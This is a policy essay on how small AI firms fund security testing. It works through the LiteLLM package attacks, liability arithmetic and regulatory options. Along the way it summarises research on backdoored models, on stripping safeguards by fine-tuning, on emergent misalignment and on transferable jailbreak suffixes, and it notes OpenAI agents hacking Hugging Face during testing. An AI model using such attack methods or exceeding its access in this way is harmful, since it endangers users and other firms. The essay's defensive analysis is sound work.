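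On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store for Python packages. The code looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the two versions.

LiteLLM says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the download count better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched a malicious version.

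PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version. Firms that had pinned an earlier version were safe. The number of victims is much harder to estimate than the number of downloads, because one company's systems may download the same package many times a day.

One victim was Mercor, the data contractor that lost work from Meta after its breach. Mercor told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists it as the first organisation to publicly confirm a breach resulting from the campaign. By then, the harm had spread from a security scanner to LiteLLM, then to Mercor, and then to people whose personal data Mercor held.

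Large AI companies may also have to respond when attackers compromise a package they didn't write. A week after the LiteLLM attack, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used programming library. In response, OpenAI (2026) replaced the security certificates for its Mac apps so that nobody could pass off a fake app as its own.

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers published another malicious version on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the key, but nobody did. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get a token that gave full control over LiteLLM's code. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had also relaxed a rule requiring a special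 account, tied to a device in its office, to approve every release, though Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the October version was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen cloud credentials could access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

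Both attacks were failures of ordinary security, so red-teaming an AI model would not have prevented them. The first began at a supplier. PyPI recommends recording the exact contents of every package a product uses and waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have protected the email startup from all three malicious versions, because PyPI blocked each within hours. The startup would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

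### An adapted model that others reuse

A startup may adapt an open model and put the result online, where a second firm downloads it and adapts it again. The second firm may rely on safety tests of the original model without realising that the first firm's training has changed how the model responds.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated a version of this problem with an image model. They trained it to read American road signs but to make mistakes when a sign carried a certain mark, then retrained it on Swedish signs, as a second company might. The retrained model still read ordinary signs well, but the mark cut its accuracy by an average of 25%. The language-model backdoors that NIST describes also survived retraining.

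Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed most of its safeguards. Ordinary training data weakened them less, but still substantially. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to about 32% of the harmful test requests, up from about 6%. For the small version of Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 16%.

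In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. A startup that tested only its model's coding after such training could miss the change.

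A fault can also pass between models through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same or a very similar base model, but startups could easily meet that condition because many of them adapt the same few open models.

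Red-teaming is more useful here than on the first two routes. A firm can run the same attacks before and after its own training, and on any adapted model it downloads. This should reveal a large loss of safeguards, though it will probably miss a backdoor. These experiments used training data the researchers had chosen for the purpose, so they show that faults can survive reuse, but not how many of the models available for download have them.

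### An attack that works on more than one model

Researchers knew long before chatbots became popular that an attack on one model could also work on another. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed pictures too slightly for people to notice, and an image model misidentified the results. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other models, including some trained on different pictures.

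Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) turned this into a practical method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They sent pictures to commercial image services and used the answers to train rough copies of the services' models. Then they altered pictures to fool the copies. These pictures fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89%.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something similar with chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program used the weights of small open models to find strings of near-gibberish that made those models obey harmful requests. The researchers then added the strings to requests for closed models. When they tried several strings for each request, at least one worked for about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2.

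Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found that attacks rarely passed from the weakest models to the strongest. This suggests that a startup with a weak model is more likely to be the victim of a transferred attack than the source of one. Attackers also don't need a startup's model to practise on, because they can download one for free.

Red-teaming can catch these attacks, but other firms benefit only if the startup shares what it finds. Suppose the tester discovers a malicious email that takes control of the startup's rented model. Other products built on that model may be vulnerable to the same attack. If the startup tells the model's provider, the provider can protect them all, but the startup earns nothing extra.

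### Why a firm tests too little

On all four routes, a firm pays for its own testing while others get much of the benefit. Suppose the email startup considers an extra $50,000 test that covers the assistant and how the startup stores customers' tokens. The test would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 5% to 2%. Such a breach would cost the startup $1 million in lost sales, repairs and legal fees.

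The test therefore saves the startup an average of $30,000 (3% × $1 million). That is $20,000 less than the test costs, so a founder who considers only the company's money will skip it.

A breach would also cost each of the 200 customers $50,000, or $10 million in total. Including their losses, the test saves 3% × $11 million, or $330,000, which is more than six times its cost. Of that saving, $300,000 goes to the customers. The harm that weak testing causes to others is its spillover, and the startup doesn't bear it unless someone makes it pay. The $330,000 excludes losses to people further along the chain, such as a patient whose details are in the hospital group's mail.

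These figures are invented, and smaller ones can reverse the answer. Counting everyone's losses, the test is worth its cost only if a breach would do more than about $1.67 million of damage ($50,000 ÷ 0.03). With ten customers instead of 200, the total loss would be $1.5 million, and skipping the test would be reasonable. The same would be true with 200 customers who would lose only $1,000 each.

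The firm's own loss may also be smaller than outsiders expect. The Next Web reports that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion a few months after its breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor might have been worth even more without the breach, but a founder who follows the news could still conclude that a fast-growing startup can survive one.

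### How contracts and liability change the sum

Customers can change the startup's decision without suing anyone. The test leaves the startup $20,000 worse off, and the average customer pays $10,000 a year. If running the test kept two such customers who would otherwise leave, the startup would roughly break even.

Customers could also pay for the test themselves, at $250 each, and each would avoid an average loss of $1,500 (3% × $50,000). But every customer would prefer the other 199 to pay, and customers would also have to believe that the test was thorough.

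Liability makes the startup bear some of its customers' losses. The table shows how much of a breach's cost the startup would pay under different arrangements, and whether the test would then be worth $50,000 to it.

| Arrangement | What a breach costs the startup | What the test saves it | Does it pay for the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to customers | $1 million | $30,000 | No |
| Each customer gets back a year's fees | $3 million | $90,000 | Yes |
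| The same, but only one customer in five can prove its claim | $1.4 million | $42,000 | No |
| Full compensation | $11 million | $330,000 | Yes |
| Full compensation, but the startup has only $1.5 million to lose | $1.5 million | $45,000 | No |

The second row resembles a common software contract that limits the supplier's liability to the fees for the past 12 months. Even this modest limit would justify the test if the startup could pay the damages. But a firm with $2 million in revenue may not have $3 million. If a breach would already bankrupt the firm, a larger claim gives it no further reason to take care.

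Insurance would give customers someone able to pay for their losses. It would also weaken the startup's reason to test, unless the insurer charged less for a tested product or refused to cover an untested one.

Another obstacle is proving where a leak began. A customer whose cloud password appears for sale may not know whether it came from the email assistant, a tampered package or an employee's laptop. The October attack on LiteLLM put at risk the credentials of anyone who installed the malicious version, but no victim had come forward five days later.

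The three cases also show how easily harm can reach people who have no contract with the developer. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. Cloudflare used Drift, but the customers whose keys appeared in Cloudflare's support messages had no agreement with Salesloft. Open-source licences usually provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability, so most firms that installed LiteLLM for free probably have no claim under the licence.

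The law can sometimes fill this gap. The GDPR, for example, lets people claim compensation for harm from unlawful handling of their personal data, even if they have no contract with the company responsible. A German supplier whose emails the assistant leaked could have such a claim, but the GDPR would not help a firm that lost only its own cloud keys.

### Large suppliers and little-used startups

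Testing only small firms would miss much of the danger, because faults also spread from large developers to smaller ones. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face, which Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* describes as a startup. In the LiteLLM and Mercor cases, the weakness reached a startup from a supplier before it reached anyone else. A fault in a popular base model could affect thousands of products at once.

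The available figures on firm size don't show whether small developers spread more harm than large ones. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* found that 74% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43% of all businesses. Large firms may attract more attacks, but they are also better equipped to notice them. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that the share of breaches involving a third party had doubled in a year, from 15% to 30%, but those third parties could be firms of any size.

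Many startups also have too few users, or too little access, to spread much harm. A homework chatbot that stores no personal data and connects to no other service could fail often without exposing another company's systems. The email startup might have no more staff than the chatbot's maker, but it has access to 200 companies' mail.

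## Lowering the cost for small firms without leaving gaps

A rule based on staff numbers would treat the homework chatbot's maker and the email startup alike. If it exempts both, the safety of 200 companies' mail depends on whatever testing the startup's customers demand. If it covers both, the chatbot's maker has to pay for tests that protect almost nobody. Any policy meant to help small firms should therefore be judged on both how much it saves them and how much risk it leaves with everyone else.

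No frontier law requires the startup to spend any of its $71,600 yearly testing budget, so removing legal duties would save it almost nothing. Making the tests cheaper could save it more.

### Exempting firms by size

An exemption for firms below a certain headcount or revenue is easy to write and check. It would also help firms with little revenue, which fixed costs burden most. The fall in new apps after the GDPR suggests that rules covering every firm can reduce the number of small products.

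Exempting firms by headcount is a problem because headcount is a poor measure of how much harm a firm can do. In the earlier example, a $50,000 test saved the startup $30,000 in expected losses and its customers $300,000. An exemption lets the startup decide whether to test, even though its customers get most of the benefit. It also gives firms a reason to keep their official headcount low. If a duty costing $71,600 a year began at 50 staff, a firm with 49 might hire contractors instead of a fiftieth employee.

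Exempting small firms from paperwork while keeping the tests is a better option. CEPS put the cost of building a full quality management system at €193,000 or more, several times the email startup's whole testing budget. A shorter set of written procedures could remove much of that cost without making the product more vulnerable to malicious emails.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

A compute threshold exempts developers whose models fall below a set size. The dispute over where to set it intensified in October 2026, after *Politico* published Anthropic's draft federal bill. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".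 He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

Sacks spoke about the threshold again on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. He argued that developers of much weaker systems would have to follow rules meant for the strongest, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

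The second half of that argument is correct but incomplete. A basic outside audit costing $300,000 to $600,000 would take 1% to 2% of revenue at a lab earning $30 million, and a far smaller share at a company earning billions. But whether the smaller lab would have to pay for one depends on what the law says beyond its 10²⁵ compute threshold.

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that this covers a small number of companies. An earlier Anthropic proposal set the revenue threshold at about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *anthropic proposes new transparency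 framework for frontier ai models*, so the company has since moved the threshold further from startups.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him describing the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", which suggests but does not confirm that the revenue and spending condition carried over from the framework. Cimino addressed four criticisms, on overriding state law, blocking models, the level of risk and updates. He was mainly answering people who thought the draft too weak, rather than Sacks.

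Under the draft bill, a lab could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would need no licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that one critic, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That would lower a small lab's costs, but by letting poor testers undercut thorough ones.

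A startup that had raised $100 million could cross the lower line of 10²⁵ operations, even after paying for staff and failed experiments. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 6.9 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. These rough figures exclude staff and failed experiments. As chips improve, firms with less money will be able to cross the lower line too, but the email startup, with $2 million in revenue, is far from being able to afford it.

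#### What Kaplan's figures change

Four days after Sacks's November remarks, Anthropic's chief science officer gave rare information about how much computation its models take. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that many used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning done after the main training run. Another user replied that the statement covers only most models, so the largest ones may well have used more.

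This weakens Sacks's premise. If a frontier model can use less than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times below it, not 100 times. But Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so some of these models could conceivably fall below 10²⁵ too.

The figures are a bigger problem for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California, New York and Illinois all use. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under those laws, and it must publish a risk summary with each new frontier model. But it wouldn't have to publish one for a new model below the threshold, however capable that model was. A rich company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the three laws.

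The table applies each line to three firms. The small lab has 40 staff, $30 million in revenue and a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The rich lab earns $2 billion from AI, and its largest model took 9 × 10²⁵.

| Line | Email startup | Small lab | Rich lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations, no money test (the EU's line for systemic risk) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 10²⁵ operations plus high revenue or spending (Anthropic's June framework) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
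| 10²⁶ operations (the three state laws) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Sacks's complaint about startups therefore fits the EU's existing threshold better than the June framework. If Congress passes a bill with a threshold at 10²⁵, small labs should first check whether it keeps the money test. Without that test, Sacks would be right about small labs, but "most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration, because most startups rent or adapt models instead of training one this large.

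A financial threshold also leaves a gap, because if a small lab's model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the lab's low revenue wouldn't make the attack less harmful. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem in its framework. It notes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense, and calls for a review, at least once a year, of who is covered.

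Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. The EU is about to try something similar alongside its AI Act, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

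The EU liability rules cover software from firms of any size and cost a firm nothing until someone makes a claim. But they mainly compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, so the hospital group could not use them to recover its losses from the leak of its business mail. As with any liability rule, a startup with only $1.5 million can't pay for $10 million of harm.

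### Tying duties to what a product can do

The email startup is dangerous because of its access, so a rule could be based on access. It might require a yearly test of any product that holds keys to more than 50 organisations' systems and can act in them without a person's approval. The test would have to include how the firm stores the keys. The rule would cover the email startup, which has 200 customers, but not the homework chatbot, regardless of how many staff its maker had.

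A rule like this also encourages firms to make their products safer. The startup could avoid the rule by asking users to approve each message before the assistant sends it, whereas it could avoid a headcount rule only by not hiring.

Such a rule would be hard to word. A rule about stored keys could have covered Drift and Context.ai, which both held keys to customers' systems. It might have missed LiteLLM, whose package did its damage while running on other firms' computers. A second clause about widely installed packages would close that gap, but it could also cover volunteers who give their code away and can't afford tests. Lawmakers would need to keep adding clauses as products change, and each one would make it harder for founders to tell whether the rule applies to them.

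The EU's high-risk list is a version of this idea, but it classifies systems by purpose rather than access. As a result, it covers a tool that ranks ten job applicants for one employer but not an assistant that handles mail for 200 companies.

Scaled duties would raise the email startup's costs, at least at first. They are better at avoiding gaps than at lowering costs, so they work best alongside something that makes testing cheaper.

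### Reduced fees, lower fines and sandboxes in the EU

The AI Act lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for technical documentation. It also requires outside bodies that assess high-risk products to consider a firm's size when setting fees. The Digital Omnibus extended several concessions to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff.

Most of this relief would do little for the email startup. Even if it added its hiring feature, it could assess that feature itself, so it would have no outside fee to reduce. A simpler quality management system would help much more. The Act as first passed offered that only to firms with fewer than ten staff, which would have excluded a firm of 12. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus opened it to small and medium-sized firms generally.

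A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is whichever is lower. The startup, with $2 million in revenue, could be fined at most about $60,000, less than it plans to spend on one year of testing. A founder who thought only about fines might skip the tests, although the authorities can also order an unsafe product off the market.

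A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, following an agreed plan. Each EU country must make one available, alone or jointly with others. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. A firm that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act and leaves with a report it can use to help show that it complies. It is still liable for any harm it causes others during the trial.

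A sandbox mainly reduces legal uncertainty. It might have saved a good deal of money for PerceptIn, which had to devise its own tests in China. The email startup is mainly uncertain whether a stranger's email can take over its assistant, and it would still need days of attacks to find out, even with a regulator's advice.

There is little evidence yet on whether this relief works. The high-risk duties themselves haven't begun, so no firm can have saved money on them. Spain started a pilot sandbox early and chose 12 high-risk systems for it in 2025, which is useful for learning but very few compared with the number of firms that build AI products.

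Regulatory sandboxes have a longer record in finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that British financial technology firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the financial regulator's sandbox, compared with firms that had not entered. That is encouraging for founders, but the finding does not show whether the products became safer.

Public money would do more if it paid directly for the tests that protect other people. The $50,000 test left the startup $20,000 worse off, so a $20,000 voucher would make it worth buying. Vouchers for 1,000 such startups would cost $20 million a year, twice the budget of the US government's AI testing centre. A government would also have to check the testers, or much of the money would go on quick scans.

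### Free shared test suites

Hundreds of startups sell assistants that read mail, and each one that tests its product has to write many of the same malicious emails. If they shared a test suite, they would only have to write those emails once. The open-source tools can already run such tests and include some general attacks, but they often lack a well-maintained set for one kind of product, with fake inboxes, invitations from strangers and attacks in several languages.

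Suppose a suite like this saved the email startup four staff days in its first exercise and one day in each of its four retests. At $800 a day, the startup would save $6,400, or 9% of its budget. If the suite cost $400,000 to build and 1,000 firms used it, that would be $400 per firm. No single startup has a reason to pay the $400,000, so the money would probably have to come from a government, an industry body or a large provider.

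The risk is that firms treat the suite as the whole test. Attackers can download it too, and a developer can block every email in it without fixing the underlying weakness. Nasr and colleagues showed that defences that do well on fixed attacks can fail badly once an attacker adapts. The organisation that runs the suite could keep a third of the attacks secret, run those itself on request, and replace them every few months with ones from recent incidents. That would cost more than posting a file online, but a pass would be better evidence that a system is secure.

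A test suite also can't cover what is specific to one product, so the startup's own staff would still need to ask what happens when, for example, a customer forwards the assistant's summary to a supplier.

### Public red-teaming

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, October 2025) proposes that governments help run red-teaming exercises in which members of the public attack AI products. The proposal responds to what the paper calls a "responsibility gap". Most people who can run expert tests at scale work for the big AI labs, while firms that build products may trust that the underlying model is safe. Public exercises would give small and medium-sized firms testers they could not otherwise afford.

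The paper describes three trials, all in late 2024:

| Trial | Who tested | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Online pilot with NIST | 457 people enrolled; any US resident aged 18 or over could join | Three language models, set up as a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and TV guide |
| Three-day event at CAMLIS, a security conference | Two teams drawn from the 30 best scorers in the online pilot | Office software with generative AI, submitted by four owners |
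| Singapore's challenge | Participants from nine countries, online and in person | Language models, for bias in different languages and cultures |

In the online pilot, people tried to make the meal planner give harmful food advice, the travel adviser invent facts, and the film guide reveal spoilers. Those who did well could go on to the conference, so the pilot was also a cheap way to find skilled testers. This is useful to founders, who have so few accredited firms to choose from.

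The conference trial is closest to what the email startup needs because it tested office products, including ones that answer questions from a user's documents. If all 30 people had worked for all three days, each of the four products would have received 22.5 person-days of testing, more than twice what the startup plans to buy for $15,000. At $800 a day, that labour would be worth $18,000. Any startup that got a place could reasonably skip its paid test that year if its customers agreed to accept the result.

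Kennedy and colleagues argue that trials like these can deliver meaningful results, and report that Singapore's exercise produced data for building new benchmarks. But they don't report how many faults people found, the cost per product, or whether the owners fixed anything. Several of the authors work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that organised the trials, and one works for the Singapore agency that was its partner. The trials show that governments and volunteers can run such events, but not yet that a startup would leave one with a safer product.

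This approach would also be hard to scale. Giving 1,000 startups the same 22 days each would take 22,000 days of skilled work, and volunteers may lose interest after testing many similar products, such as email assistants. Because owners apply to take part, a firm with something to hide can choose not to.

### Putting duties on the base model's maker

Thousands of products may use one company's model, so the cost of testing that model can be spread across them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends its lowest assurance level, priced at $300,000 to $600,000, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. If 5,000 products used a model and its maker passed on the whole $600,000, the cost would average $120 per product.

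Existing duties don't give small firms the information they most need. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell the firms that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits, but it doesn't specifically require them to share a prompt injection score. Anthropic's June framework would make large developers test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and publish the results. Those categories would rarely cover a hijacked email assistant.

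It would help the startup more if the provider had to publish, for every version of a model, how often malicious emails and web pages take control of it. If that halved the four days the staff spend comparing base models, it would save $1,600. The provider could also give 30 days' notice before changing a model, so that the startup could retest before its customers received the new version. It could also be required to accept fault reports from small customers and warn other users of the same model.

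Like the provider's own tests, these duties can't cover the parts the startup built, including its store of customers' keys. The thefts at Salesloft and Context.ai would have happened even if the underlying models had passed every test. The duties are also hard to enforce for free models, since a startup can download one from a foreign developer that has no reason to comply.

### Which policies would reach the email startup

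| Policy | What it saves the startup | Risk it leaves with others | Does it reach the startup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by size | Almost nothing today | Whatever the firm chooses not to test | No, it lets the startup off |
| Compute threshold | Nothing | Faults in products built on other firms' models | No |
| Duties scaled to access | Nothing; adds the cost of a test | Products that the wording misses | Yes |
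| EU fee cuts and sandboxes | Little, unless it adds the hiring feature | Little from fee cuts; more from low fines | Only if it applies, or enters a high-risk use |
| Test voucher | $20,000 of a $50,000 test | Careless testing, if nobody checks the testers | Yes, if access decides who gets one |
| Free shared suite | About $6,400 a year | New attacks and faults peculiar to one product | Yes, if it chooses to use it |
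| Public red-teaming | Up to $15,000 in a year when it gets a place | Changes made after the event | Only if it applies and is chosen |
| Duties on the model's maker | About $1,600 a year | Permissions, stored keys and the startup's own code | Only through the model |

The savings in the table are guesses about one invented firm, but the last column doesn't depend on them. The rules based on firm size and compute, which get most of the political attention, are the ones that miss a firm with 12 staff and access to 200 companies' mail.

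If a government adopted an access rule and the startup had to buy the $50,000 test every year on top of its present testing budget, its testing would cost $121,600, or 6.1% of revenue, which is a lot for a young firm. The voucher, the shared suite and better information from the model's maker would reduce the cost to $93,600, or 4.7%. In a year when the startup won a place in a public exercise, it would pay $78,600, only $7,000 more than its present budget.

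The homework chatbot's maker would owe nothing under the access rule. It could run the free test suite in an afternoon and spend the next day reviewing the answers that pupils should not have seen.
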